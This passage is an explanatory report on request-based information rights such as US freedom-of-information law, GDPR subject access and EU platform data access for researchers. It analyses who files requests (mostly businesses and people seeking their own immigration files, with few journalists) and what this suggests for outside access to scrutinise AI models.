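# Who uses rights to information on request, and what that means for outside scrutiny of AI

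## What a right to information on request is, and how its use is counted

A right to information on request is a right to obtain unpublished information by asking for it. The best-known examples are freedom-of-information laws, under which a member of the public can write to a government agency and get copies of its records. Others apply to private organisations too. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, lets people obtain the data that a company or public office keeps about them. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, lets approved researchers obtain internal data from the largest social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Some companies, including AI developers, run their own access programmes, which researchers can apply to join.

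A right to information on request does nothing until somebody uses it. An agency that must publish its budget does so whether or not anyone reads it, but if the law only lets people ask for the budget, the figures stay in the files until someone learns of the right, wants the figures and sends a request. The effect of such a law therefore depends heavily on who asks and who never does, and the same would be true of any scheme that let outsiders apply to examine an AI model.

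### The parts of the right

A *request-based access right* is a right or programme under which information is released only when someone asks for it and meets the conditions. The *holder* is the public body or company with the information, and the *gatekeeper* is whoever decides on the request, which may be the holder itself. A full description of such a right covers who may ask, for what, from which holder, who decides, by when, at what cost, and what appeal there is. The table compares four regimes on these points, with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, as the example of a company-run programme.

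| | US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) | GDPR subject access | DSA researcher access | Company programme (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Any person | Any person, about themselves | Researchers at a research organisation, independent of commercial interests | Researchers at academic or research bodies; nonprofits doing research |
| For what | Agency records | Their personal data and how the holder uses it | Non-public data for studying systemic risks in the EU | Up to $1,000 of credit for using public models |
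| Holder | Federal agencies | Any organisation handling personal data | Platforms and search engines with over 45 million monthly EU users | The company |
| Who decides | The agency | The organisation | The regulator where the platform has its EU base | The company |
| By when | 20 working days, plus 10 in unusual circumstances | One month, plus up to two | 80 working days, longer with reasons | Review every three months |
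| Cost | Depends on the requester | Normally free | No fee, but the applicant needs data safeguards | Free |
| Appeal | Agency head, then federal court | Data protection regulator or court | Reasons, and a fresh application | None in law |

The regimes differ most in who may ask. FOIA, in *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* of the US Code, has no test of citizenship or purpose, though intelligence agencies may not release records to foreign governments. Under the GDPR, anyone may make a *subject access request*, a request for the personal data that an organisation holds about them. Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, advises that people need not give a reason. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes amendments before the European Parliament that could let employers and platforms resist requests made for purposes other than data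 protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. The member states' governments agreed their own position on the package in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the amendments are not yet law.

Anyone can apply under the DSA as well, but few kinds of applicant can succeed. According to the guide for applicants in *Article 40 DSA* (2025), by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, applicants must belong to a research organisation, which can include a civil society group that does scientific research. They must also be independent of commercial interests (disclosing a conflict is not enough), reveal their funding, show that they can protect the data, and promise to publish their results free of charge. Those who meet the conditions become *vetted researchers*. A freelance journalist with no such affiliation can ask only for data that is already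 public on the platform.

Under FOIA and the GDPR, the holder rules on requests for its own information, and the appeal exists to correct for that. A refused FOIA requester has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency and can then sue. The judge considers the matter afresh, and the agency has to justify the withholding. An agency that misses its deadline generally loses the right to charge search fees, and the requester can go straight to court. Under the DSA, an independent regulator decides, and most of the ways to object are open to the platform rather than the researcher. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lets a platform that disputes the regulator's decision ask for mediation, which the regulator may decline. A rejected researcher gets the reasons and, as Coimisiún na Meán notes, may apply again.

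Only FOIA sets different fees for different types of requester. *FOIA Terms of Art* (2026), a note from the Office of Government Information Services, the federal FOIA ombuds office, sets out three fee categories. Agencies can charge commercial users for searching, reviewing and copying records. Universities, noncommercial scientific institutions and the news media pay only for copying, after 100 free pages. Everybody else pays for searching and copying, after two free hours of searching and 100 free pages. Any requester can also seek a fee waiver by showing that disclosure would contribute significantly to public understanding of government. Being unable to pay is not a ground for a waiver, and journalists do not qualify automatically. Under the GDPR, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The Right of Access*, a holder can charge for a first copy, or refuse it, only if it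 proves that the request was manifestly unfounded or excessive.

Company-run programmes are a borderline case of the definition. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* offers credit for the company's API, through which outside software sends queries to a model, and the credit buys use of models already on public sale. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program* offers similar free credits for research on safety topics that the company considers high priority, and notes that anyone can open an account and use its Claude models without applying. Applicants are therefore mainly asking for a subsidy. They can use the models for scrutiny, but this is much less than *access for scrutiny*, which is given so that outsiders can examine a model or its maker, including things that customers never see. The company can also change the terms. OpenAI reopened its programme to applications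 in February 2025 "after making updates", and a forum thread, *Researcher Access Program Application*, quotes terms under which credits could take up to four weeks to arrive after each quarterly review. Platform research in Europe used to work in much the same way. Before the DSA, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers depended on the platforms' voluntary initiatives.

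### Requests, publication, inspection and audit

There are three other ways to get information from a holder, and the DSA text published by the Council of the EU includes all three alongside researcher requests.

The law also requires some information to be published without a request. Very large platforms must keep a searchable public archive of the advertisements they carry, showing who paid for each one and which groups the advertiser targeted, and must report on their content moderation at least every six months. Everyone gets the same material, but legislators decided in advance what it would include, so a researcher may find nothing there on a question the legislators did not foresee.

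The regulator has the power to inspect platforms. It can demand data, require a platform to explain how its algorithms work, search premises and question staff. A platform that refuses an inspection risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual worldwide turnover. Outside researchers have no powers like these. But the regulator may use the data it demands only to check compliance with the law and must protect trade secrets, so the public may learn little of what it finds.

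In an audit, the platform pays an independent firm to check whether it meets its legal obligations. The firm gives an opinion (positive, positive with comments, or negative), and the platform must publish the report within three months of receiving it. Auditors may see far more than a vetted researcher would, but they are the platform's contractors and check a list of obligations that someone else wrote.

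A right to information on request lets an outsider choose the question, which is the main reason to want such a right for scrutiny. It also means the right can go unused, because someone has to volunteer to make a request, whereas a body with a legal duty or a budget starts a publication, inspection or audit.

Counting use is complicated because records first released on request may later be published. Under FOIA, an agency must post a released record online once people have requested it three or more times. Nobody then needs to request it, so requests can fall to zero even as more people read it.

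### Where use is lost

Between the passing of a law and a published finding there are seven stages at which possible users can drop out. A person has to be entitled to ask, be aware of the right, want something it covers, and apply. The gatekeeper then has to approve the request, the requester has to receive the material, and, where the aim is to inform others, somebody has to publish what it shows. If *N* people are entitled, and *a*, *w* and *p* are the shares who pass the stages of awareness, wanting and applying, the number of requests *R* is

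*R* = *N* × *a* × *w* × *p*

and the number of published results is *R* multiplied by three more shares, for approval, receipt and publication. A count of requests gives *R* and nothing else. The same *R* can come from a large *N* and a tiny *a*, or from a small *N* nearly all of whom applied, and it has no bearing at all on what happened afterwards.

Not making a request is not always a loss, since some people have no question to ask. Publication matters only for some requests. A woman who wants her own immigration file, for example, has succeeded once she has it. The approval rate also depends on who applies. People who expect a refusal, or who give up when they see the paperwork, are never counted as refusals, so a high approval rate may mean only that people with doubtful cases did not apply. This matters for the DSA, where *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services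 Act* (2025) found that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hinder research.

The number of requests can differ from the number of people making them. The DSA portal takes one application per platform, so a project comparing four platforms produces four applications, while one application can name any number of researchers. FOIA sets no general limit on how many requests one person can file.

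The official counts also cover different stages. US agencies must report each year how many requests they received and processed, how many they refused and why, how many appeals they handled, and how long everything took. They do not have to report what anyone did with the records. The DSA's public portal has a summary of each approved request but no details of rejected ones, so counting its entries gives only the number of approvals. GDPR requests go directly to whoever holds the data, and the regulation does not require holders to report them.

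An example with invented numbers shows how much a total can leave out. Two regimes each receive 200 requests in a year.

| Stage (invented figures) | Regime A | Regime B |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled | 10,000 | 400 |
| Aware | 500 | 360 |
| Wanting | 250 | 250 |
| Applying | 200 | 200 |
| Approved | 180 | 30 |
| Receiving | 170 | 20 |
| Publishing | 120 | 10 |

The main problem in Regime A is awareness. Only one entitled person in twenty has heard of the right, but those who use it do well. In Regime B nearly everyone knows about the right and half of them use it, but the gatekeeper turns down 85% of applications. Doubling awareness in Regime A, with every other share unchanged, would give 400 requests and 240 publications. This is optimistic, because people who have not heard of a right are probably less interested in it than those who have. Making everyone in Regime B aware of the right would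 add only about 22 requests and one publication. Approving 90% of applications there, as Regime A does, would raise publications from 10 to 60. An official who knew only that each regime had 200 requests could not tell which remedy each one needed.

### Who is asking, and two predictions

A total also leaves out who sent the requests. Three types matter most. A *commercial requester* is a company, law firm or reseller that asks for business reasons. A *first-person request* is one for records about the requester, such as that immigration file. A *public-interest requester* is a journalist, academic, nonprofit or citizen who asks in order to examine the holder or inform others about it. FOIA's fee categories match these types only roughly, because someone seeking their own file would ordinarily fall into the same residual category as a curious citizen. The categories would still be a useful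 start, and agencies already have to assign them to work out fees, but the statute's annual reporting requirements don't include a breakdown by category. Anyone who wants to know who uses FOIA has to get the request logs and classify the entries.

That gap bears on two predictions about what would happen if outsiders could request access to scrutinize frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The capture prediction is that well-resourced requesters would displace or steer the scrutiny the access was meant to allow. The non-use prediction is that hardly anyone would ask, because they had not heard of the right, did not want access, thought asking would take too much time or money, or expected a refusal.

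A large share of requests from companies would not by itself prove capture, since those requests may take nothing away from other people's. Showing capture requires knowing who asked and what happened to the other requesters, while showing non-use requires some idea of how many people could have asked and had a reason to. The predictions of capture and non-use can also both come true, if applicants without money or lawyers drop out early and the few who remain have both.

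## Who files freedom-of-information requests

The US Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act in 1966 so that the public, legislators and above all the press could find out what federal agencies were doing. In *First-Person FOIA* (2018), the law professor Margaret Kwoka traces that aim through the committee reports of the time and notes how much journalists did to get the law written and passed. Reporters were meant to obtain records and publish what they found, so that voters, courts and the agencies themselves could act on it.

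Congress let people request records for any purpose, but it expected files about private individuals to stay mostly out of reach. A 1966 House report gave the example of a tax ruling, where the public needs to know the policy but not the taxpayer's name, and two of the law's exemptions let agencies withhold records to protect personal privacy. But an agency cannot cite a person's privacy as a reason to withhold records from that person, so immigrants, hospital patients and workers with discrimination complaints can get their own files. By 1980 the Department of Justice was advising agencies on how to handle requests from people seeking their own files, and today most requests are of this kind.

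Reporters have used the law as Congress hoped. The New York Times spent two years in court to get summaries of interviews with Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who had tried to bring down an airliner on Christmas Day 2009. The summaries bore on the strength of the evidence against Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen whom the Obama administration killed in a drone strike. The investigative news organisation ProPublica obtained the letters that the Department of Health and Human Services uses to close complaints about breaches of patients' privacy, and showed that the department rarely fined anyone, even repeat offenders.

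Reporters have sent few freedom-of-information requests. In 1978, government auditors examined 2,515 requests and found that 21, less than 1%, came from the news media. In a 2001 master's thesis, Michael Doyle put the media's share in 1999 at 1.2% at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 3.8% at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and 5% at the Department of Health and Human Services. Public-interest groups sent 2.3% of requests at the EPA and 1.7% at the FDA.

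### Counting from the logs

The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) covers request volumes, outcomes, backlogs, staff and costs for all 117 agencies subject to the law, but not who made the requests. Researchers therefore rely on FOIA logs, the lists that agencies keep of the requests they receive. No rule specifies what a log must contain, and many agencies publish only a few of its fields. Researchers often have to request the log under FOIA, wait for it, and then sort the entries.

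*Frequent Filers* (2006), a report by the Coalition of Journalists for Open Government, examined who filed requests in September 2005. The coalition, an alliance of more than 30 journalism groups, asked 20 US federal departments and agencies for their request logs. It got usable logs from 11 Cabinet-level departments and six large agencies, covering 6,439 requests. Businesses, including law firms and data brokers, sent 61% of them, journalists 6% and nonprofits 3%. The rest were classed as "other" and came mostly from private citizens, among them a divorcee searching for hidden assets, some UFO enthusiasts, and a cryptologist who wanted an intelligence report he had worked on years earlier.

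In the month just after Hurricane Katrina struck, law firms sent at least 671 freedom-of-information requests and journalists sent 373. The journalists' total was probably higher than usual, because reporters were asking about relief contracts and environmental damage.

The Coalition's percentages are approximate. Its four categories add up to 6,595 rather than 6,439, mostly because the EPA's row does not add up, so a share could be off by about a point. More important, the Coalition meant to count only requests about somebody other than the requester. It left out the Social Security Administration and the departments of Veterans Affairs and of Health and Human Services, which received the most requests at the time, because over 90% of their requests came from people seeking their own records. The State Department sent nothing, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which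 handles complaints of discrimination at work, replied that it had no such log. Homeland Security, now by far the biggest recipient, appears in the table with 34 requests. Daniel Metcalfe, who then ran the Justice Department's information office, called 61% "way too high an estimate on a government-wide basis", and later counts support his view.

Max Galka, a data analyst, built a much larger collection for a project called FOIA Mapper, with 229,000 requests to 85 agencies. Journalists had sent 7.6% of them, the figure people usually quote from the collection (Schouten, 2017, *Who files the most FOIA requests?*). They were the largest group at only one agency, the Secret Service. The two largest groups overall were businesses, including law firms, with 55.7% of requests, and private individuals, with 20.1% (Nieman Lab, 2017).

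That leaves about 17% for everybody else, including political parties. Galka told the radio programme On the Media that three Democratic Party committees together filed about 5,000 requests a year, more than any news organisation. Most were for an agency's correspondence with a named politician, in the hope of finding something to use in a campaign.

### People asking for their own files

Kwoka studied the kind of office that the Coalition had chosen to leave out. For fiscal 2015 (October 2014 to September 2015), 364 federal offices reported their FOIA work to the Justice Department, and 55 received more than a thousand requests. She picked the 22 whose work made it likely that people would want their own files, and asked each for its log of requests. Six sent logs she could use. She took the logs of the three immigration agencies from public websites: Citizenship and Immigration Services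 (USCIS), which decides on visas, green cards and citizenship; Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people; and Customs and Border Protection.

At some agencies, Kwoka identified first-person requests from redactions in the request logs. Agencies black out private individuals' names when they release these logs, so an entry with a blacked-out subject is a request for records about a particular person. She counted these entries as first-person because hardly anyone except that person or their lawyer could get such records. At other agencies, she used the type of file requested, or whether the agency had also handled the request under the Privacy Act of 1974, which gives people access to federal records about themselves.

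| Agency, fiscal 2015 | Requests in the log | First-person share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| USCIS | 165,233 | 99% | Subject blacked out |
| ICE | 100,762 | 98% | Subject blacked out |
| Customs and Border Protection | 53,917 | 97% | Subject still under review, presumably for privacy |
| EEOC | 17,025 | Over 95% | Request for a discrimination case file |
| Veterans Health Administration | 26,395 | At least 77% | Handled under the Privacy Act as well |

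The press files few requests by comparison. Kwoka searched ICE's log for eleven news organisations that cover immigration, including the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Associated Press, and found 24 requests in total. The news media sent 352 requests to the Veterans Health Administration, 1.3% of the total there. They sent 84 of the 2,569 requests to the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division, which enforces minimum-wage and overtime law. That is about 3% (the article gives 7%, which does not match its own figures), and 64 of the 84 came from BuzzFeed News.

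People use FOIA for this because they usually have no other way to see the file. Immigrants facing deportation cannot demand the government's evidence through discovery, as a defendant in an ordinary American lawsuit can. The file may hold past applications, interview notes and records of earlier arrests at the border. Kwoka interviewed seven immigration lawyers, some of whom file a FOIA request for every client they defend against deportation. Others described filing requests before a client takes a risk. For example, someone who entered the country illegally may have to leave to apply for a green card, and may never be allowed back if the file shows a formal removal years ago rather than a voluntary return.

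Kwoka's article opens with the case of a Salvadoran man it calls WM. His lawyer asked USCIS for his file on April 22, 2014. The file arrived on June 21 and showed that the agency had ended his protected status by mistake, but by then the government had deported him. His lawyers said he could have avoided deportation if the file had come in time. All the immigration lawyers Kwoka interviewed had seen answers arrive too late to help a client.

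Workers also use these requests to get their case files. When the EEOC finishes investigating a complaint, it sends the worker only its decision and a summary, and the worker then has 90 days to sue. The employer's written defence and the evidence attached to it are in the case file. The employment lawyers Kwoka interviewed request the file whenever a client decides to go to court.

About 70% of the 22,365 requests in the Social Security Administration's log were for copies of applications for Social Security numbers, or for data extracted from them, and the main motive seems to be family history. The subject is usually a dead relative, so these are not first-person requests in the strict sense, but Kwoka groups them with first-person requests because they also serve a private interest.

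In *Saving the Freedom of Information Act* (2021), Kwoka extended the count to the whole government. The summary of the chapter *It Is Not the News Media* (2021) calls the estimate "necessarily imperfect". According to *FOIA As It Is—and As It Could Be*, a review by Sumar, a newsroom lawyer at the New York Times, the book's main result is that the news media send 2.6% of requests, about a third of FOIA Mapper's figure. In slides for testimony in Oregon, Kwoka (2022) broke down requests at 60 agencies, which received 577,892 in fiscal 2016, or 73% of that year's total. First-person requests made up 67%, commercial requests 8% and news media requests 2%. She could not identify the type of the other 23%. If those were divided in the same way as the rest, the media's share would be 2.6%, so the slides and the book may be reporting the same count on different bases, but the rounding is too coarse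 to be sure.

### Why the counts disagree

| Count | Requests covered | Press | Business | Own records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of Journalists for Open Government, September 2005 | 6,439 at 17 departments and agencies | 6% | 61% | Mostly left out by design |
| FOIA Mapper, as reported by Schouten and Nieman Lab | 229,000 at 85 agencies | 7.6% | 55.7%, with law firms | No separate figure |
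| Kwoka, fiscal 2016 | 577,892 at 60 agencies | 2% | 8% | 67% |

The press figures are closer than they seem. Kwoka's breakdown includes first-person requests, which the Coalition mostly excluded from its own. Without them, 33% of Kwoka's total remains, and the press's 2 points are 6% of that. Because the slides round to whole numbers, the true share could be anywhere from about 4.5% to 7.6%, a range that includes both earlier results. The three counts are therefore consistent with journalists sending around one in sixteen of the requests that are not about the requester.

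The figures for business are harder to reconcile. After the same subtraction, commercial requesters account for 24% of the remaining requests in Kwoka's data, and unidentified requesters account for 70%. If all the unidentified requests came from businesses, the commercial share would be 94%. The Coalition's 61% falls within that range, but the range is so wide that this is weak evidence that the two sources agree.

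The choice of agencies explains much of the gap. USCIS and ICE together logged about 266,000 requests in fiscal 2015, more than FOIA Mapper's whole collection, so its percentages depend heavily on how many immigration entries Galka obtained. Commercial requesters sent between 57% and 96% of requests at eight other agencies in Kwoka's slides, including the EPA, the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The Coalition found much the same in 2005, when businesses sent 661 of the SEC's 703 requests and 99% of those at the Defense Supply Centers, where companies ask for records on government contracts. Almost every request to the Parole Commission came from a prisoner.

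How researchers classify law firms makes an even bigger difference, and they disagree on it. FOIA Mapper counted law firms with businesses, while Kwoka assigned a lawyer's request to the client if it sought the client's own file. At ICE, only 28% of requests came from individuals with no organisation behind them. Sixty-seven organisations had sent more than 100 requests each, and all of them appear to be law firms, mostly small ones. The busiest, Rudolph, Baker & Associates, seems to have had two partners. A researcher who sorts ICE's log by sender will find mainly law firms and may conclude that businesses dominate it, but 98% of the requests are first-person, meaning that they seek the requester's or client's own file. When asking who benefits, it is surely better to count the client, since the firm needs the file only to defend them.

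Kwoka's rule is also hard to apply in some cases. The most frequent requester at the Veterans Health Administration, with 627 requests, was EMSI, a company that fetches medical records for insurers. She counted these requests as first-person because the insurance applicants had authorised them, but acknowledged that EMSI could equally be called a commercial reseller. At the EEOC, an employer can also ask for the case file once the worker has sued, and the most frequent requester, with 762 requests, was Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers in workplace-safety cases. Some of the "first-person" requests there may come from companies in disputes with their own employees. In the 2018 article, Kwoka also thought that lawyers' requests to the Wage and Hour Division about a client's employer could count as a kind of first-person request. In the 2022 slides, 57% of that division's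 requests are classed as commercial.

Agencies' own labels for requesters are no more reliable. The 2006 study found that the Army classed almost every requester as "other", which let businesses pay lower fees. At the SEC in 2013, the news media sent either 23% or 3% of requests, depending on how a single requester is classified. Five firms that sell research to investors sent 11% of all requests in the FOIA Mapper collection, nearly all to the SEC. Galka told On the Media that some firms of this kind post a little of what they obtain on their websites and so pass as news media. If Galka had counted all five firms as press, journalists' share could have reached almost 19%.

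Brokers hide who wants the information. A company that does not want its interest known can hire a professional requester, and the log then shows only the broker's name. The Coalition put brokers at more than 15% of commercial requests in one passage and at a quarter in another; its table supports the lower figure, with 601 out of 3,918. Most of their clients are corporations, so attributing these requests to the clients would seldom change the type of requester, but it would change the number of users. Input, a firm that sells data on government contracts, filed 2,054 requests in a year, and outsiders cannot tell how many customers were behind them.

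### The newest totals and the share of immigration files

Federal agencies received 1,707,197 requests in fiscal 2025, according to the Department of Justice. That was a record, 14% more than the year before and 2.4 times the 713,168 received in fiscal 2015. Homeland Security received 60% of them, followed by Justice with 9%, Veterans Affairs with 7%, the Department of War (formerly Defense) with 5% and Health and Human Services with 3%.

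Requests to the Department of Homeland Security passed a million, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*, up from 911,535 in fiscal 2024 (Blutstein's *FOIA News*, 2025) and 281,138 in fiscal 2015. The department accounts for about three quarters of the growth in the government's total over the decade. Requests to all other agencies also grew, by about 59%, so immigration does not explain the whole rise.

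The Justice Department does not report how many requests concern immigration files, but Kwoka's slides include a rough estimate. She counted about 96% of Homeland Security's requests as first-person immigration requests, then added those sent to the Justice Department's immigration courts, the State Department and two smaller offices. The total was roughly 461,000 of 860,000 requests, or 54%. She did not state the year, but the total fits fiscal 2018 or 2019.

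If the 96% still held in fiscal 2025, Homeland Security's immigration requests alone would be about 57% of everything the government received, before counting the courts. The second digit is unreliable, since the 96% is several years old and Kwoka presented it as rough. But unless the 96% is badly wrong, immigration files are the largest single use of the law.

### The pattern in Canada

Canada also gives the public a right to request federal records, and unlike the American statistics, its official statistics sort requests by type of requester. In 2024–25, businesses sent 46.3% of requests and the media 2.9%, according to the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *Observations on the state of the access to information system (2024-2025)*. Members of the public sent about 35%, and academics and other organisations together sent about 8%. The remaining 8% came from people who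 declined to identify themselves.

Immigration requests make up an even larger share of the total in Canada than in the United States. The immigration department received 83.3% of access requests, according to the Government of Canada's *Access to Information and Privacy Statistical Report for 2024–2025 Fiscal Year*. When the Commissioner's office leaves that department out, the business share falls from 46.3% to 18.8%. Together, these figures imply that businesses send a little over half of the immigration department's requests. These businesses are presumably mostly lawyers and consultants acting for applicants. Canada's official statistics classify requests by sender, as FOIA Mapper did, so they count many people's requests for their own files as business requests.

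Leaving out immigration could also raise the media's share of requests. All the other departments together receive only 16.7% of requests. If every media request went to them, the media would account for about 17% of the requests they receive, which is the highest share possible.

The Canadian statistics also show how much a group's share of requests can change even if the group sends the same number. Total access requests fell by 27.6% in 2024–25. *A shrinking landscape for transparency*, by the journalist Dean Beeby, reports the government's explanation, which he obtained through an access request. The main cause was that more people were asking the border agency for their files under the Privacy Act, a separate law on personal information, so their requests no longer counted as access requests. The Information Commissioner had tabled a special report on the rising number of requests to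 the agency, according to the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *2024-2025 Annual Report*. If journalists sent the same number of requests in both years, their share would have risen from 2.1% to 2.9%.

Canada repeats the American pattern, with the press under 3% and immigration files far ahead of everything else, but it does not show whether the pattern holds in countries that handle personal files differently. In the United Kingdom, section 40 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts a requester's own personal data, so people who want their own files have to make a subject access request under data protection law. The GDPR gives people in the EU a similar separate route. Where people use that route, freedom-of-information totals will include fewer requests for people's own files, and the press would probably have a larger share of the remaining requests even if reporters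 ask no more often than American ones. The American percentages are therefore not a reliable guide to such countries.

### Journalists, academics and nonprofits

In every count that spans many agencies, the press has sent less than a tenth of requests, from the auditors' 21 of 2,515 in 1978 to Canada's 2.9% in 2024–25. This finding looks secure because it holds under every method except counting financial resellers as journalists. Reporters' share is higher in a few places. They sent 30% of requests to the office of the Secretary of Defense in Kwoka's slides, 21% at the Secret Service, 13% at the Transportation Security Administration and 12% at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

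There is less evidence on nonprofits and academics. The Coalition attributed 3% of requests to nonprofits, a category that also included scientific and educational bodies, and a fifth of these requests went to the National Archives. Canada's 8% figure combines academics with other organisations. A post on the blog Notice & Comment cites Kwoka's book as finding that only a small percentage of requests come from the news media or other requesters with an oversight purpose, such as academic researchers. No count separates professors from think tanks or campaign groups.

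Private citizens are even harder to classify, because request logs don't distinguish those who want to examine an agency from those settling a private matter. The Coalition's "other" category, a third of its total, included both kinds, and Kwoka's unidentified 23% may include some too. The share of requests that serve public scrutiny is therefore probably higher than the combined share from journalists, academics and nonprofits, but nobody has measured by how much.

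The press's share of requests is also a poor measure of how much scrutiny is going on. If the press had sent as many requests in fiscal 2025 as in fiscal 2015, its share would still have dropped by more than half, because immigrants and their lawyers filed so many more. Requests also differ in their effects. ProPublica's letters informed anyone who read the story, while WM's file mattered to WM and his family. Kwoka mentions a nonprofit that had documented hundreds of news stories based on FOIA records, which is few compared with 700,000 requests a year but a fairly large contribution to journalism.

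Journalists' share of requests may be low because they have little use for old records, or because they want the records but don't expect to get them in time. There is more evidence for the second explanation. Reporters told the Coalition in 2006 that FOIA took too long for ordinary newsgathering and was better suited to long investigations. Kwoka describes a reporter who won an appeal months after the story could have made the most difference. Sumar, whose job is advising reporters, says that those who are unwilling to sue, as many are, wait months or years. Journalists make up only 1% to 2% of those who do sue over refusals, according to Kwoka's *FOIA, Inc* (2015). None of this evidence shows how many reporters never file a request.

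A group that files a large share of requests may still fare badly. USCIS runs the largest FOIA programme in the federal government. According to Government Executive's *USCIS’ arbitrarily strict FOIA policy is keeping some migrants from receiving their immigration records* (2025), an agency employee told Congress in December 2025 that USCIS had been finding ways since 2024 to reject migrants' requests so that it would appear to comply with a court order. If this is true, and if people refiled after the agency rejected their requests, the rejections would have increased the count of immigration requests.

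Across the government, agencies closed almost half of the requests they processed in fiscal 2025 without deciding whether to release anything, most often because they found no records. The Justice Department's figures do not separate reporters from companies or immigrants here either, so they cannot show which groups got what they asked for. They also cannot show whether reporters wait longer because so many others are in the queue, as Kwoka suspects. The logs could settle both points if they gave the type of requester, the outcome and the dates each request arrived and closed. Kwoka asked 22 agencies for logs with nearly all of those fields, and six sent logs complete enough to use.

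## When heavy use by companies and experts amounts to capture

Companies make a large share of the requests for other people's records, but request logs do not show whether this harms anyone else. In 2017 the law professor David Pozen nonetheless wrote of "corporate capture", a phrase that Wagner and Cuillier (2024) take up in *Tale of two requesters*. Pozen argued that FOIA channels public money to private industry, lets companies profit from knowing what others do not, gives them leverage over agencies in lawsuits and negotiations, and makes the law less participatory. Most of this could be true even if every journalist got a prompt and complete answer.

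People use the word *capture* for at least four situations. Companies may send most of the requests. People with money and skill may get better answers than everyone else. Companies' requests may take up staff time that other requests need, so other people wait longer or get nothing (*crowding out*). And companies may control what gets asked, by choosing other people's questions or by shaping the rules and the available records (*steering*). Only crowding out and steering are capture as the capture prediction uses the word. Unequal answers may just reflect differences in what people ask for.

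### A worked example

Suppose companies file 300 requests with an office in one year and academics file 50 (invented numbers). Every request takes the same work, the two groups' requests arrive evenly mixed, and the office answers them in order of arrival.

If the office can answer 100 of the 350 requests it receives in a year, it answers on average 86 from companies and 14 from academics. Without the company requests, it would have answered all 50 academic requests, so the companies displaced 36 of them. If the office can answer 400 requests a year, it answers every request and the companies displace none, although they still send 86% of the total.

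More generally, if academics file *A* requests, companies file *B*, and the office can answer *C*, the number of academic requests displaced is

min(*A*, *C*) − *A* × min(1, *C* / (*A* + *B*))

This is zero whenever *C* is at least *A* + *B*, however large *B* may be. Reserving places for academics changes the result only when the office is too small:

| Office (invented figures) | Company requests answered | Academic requests answered | Academic requests displaced |
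|---|---|---|---|
| 100 places, order of arrival | 86 | 14 | 36 |
| 100 places, 20 reserved for academics | 73 | 27 | 23 |
| 100 places, 50 reserved for academics | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 400 places, order of arrival | 300 | 50 | 0 |
| 400 places, 50 reserved for academics | 300 | 50 | 0 |

The reservation shifts 36 answers from companies to academics. In practice the small office would carry its unanswered requests into the next year, so most of the companies' loss would be delay. If both groups kept filing at the same rate and the office always took the oldest request first, somebody who applied on the last day of the first year would wait two and a half years.

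Reserving places for some requesters does not make their requests more likely to be granted. Suppose the larger office grants 270 of the companies' 300 requests but only 25 of the academics' 50, because the companies know exactly which documents exist. The academics succeed much less often, but the companies have taken nothing from them. Advice on wording requests, or a cheap appeal, would help the academics more than a quota.

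Companies can also steer scrutiny when a quota reserves places for academics. Suppose the office grants all 50 academic requests, but companies pay for 40 of the projects and choose their questions. The companies have then captured most of the scrutiny, even though the academics have their places and a 100% success rate.

### Company use at six American agencies

Kwoka's *FOIA, Inc.* is the main study of how companies use the American law. She asked nearly two dozen agencies for their request logs for fiscal 2013, and six sent complete, usable data. The figures below come from a review of the article on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, and from her follow-up essay, *Inside FOIA, Inc.* (2016).

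| Agency, fiscal 2013 | Requests | Commercial share | Typical requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Logistics Agency, which buys military supplies | 4,420 | 96% | Summaries of bids for contracts |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 9,737 | 79% | Records on a particular property |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 10,167 | About 75% | Factory inspection reports |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 12,091 | 69% | Expired confidential filings, investigation files |
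| National Institutes of Health | 1,198 | Just over a third | Mixed; 15% from educational institutions |
| Federal Trade Commission | 1,538 | About a third | Individuals' own consumer complaints |

The essay also prints 85% for the FDA, but it says three-quarters elsewhere, and Kwoka's later slides have 74.9%.

Similar shares come from different kinds of use. At the EPA, consulting firms wanted to know whether land was contaminated before a client bought it. Only six senders made more than 100 requests there, and none made more than 180. At the SEC, one firm, SECProbes, sent 2,498 requests, about a fifth of the total, and the agency classified it as news media. Resellers like this one request documents that companies filed with the SEC in confidence, some as soon as the confidentiality order expires, typically after ten years. Other firms ask whether the SEC has investigated a company that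 a client plans to buy. The SEC's chief FOIA officer told Kwoka that such firms learn as much from a reply that there are no records as from the records themselves.

The FDA's most frequent requesters were resellers rather than drug companies. One of them, FDA News, charged $997 a year for access to inspection reports, or $117 for a single report. Day & Day, which resells the Defense Logistics Agency's contract documents, charged $1,800 a year.

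Almost nobody in Congress foresaw this. Michael Doyle, whose thesis measured the media's share of requests, searched the law's history and found only two mentions of business use. One member of Congress wanted the maritime industry to be able to look into certain government subsidies, and another thought that a losing bidder might want to know why it had lost. Both were thinking of oversight rather than of companies using requests to supply a subscription database.

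Even so, companies do not seem to have pushed out an earlier generation of reporters. A 1972 congressional survey found that nearly half of requesters were businesses or law firms. Government auditors attributed 58% of requests in 1978 to them and under 1% to the press. So either companies crowded reporters out within the law's first few years, or most reporters never wanted to use FOIA heavily.

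### Who gets the records

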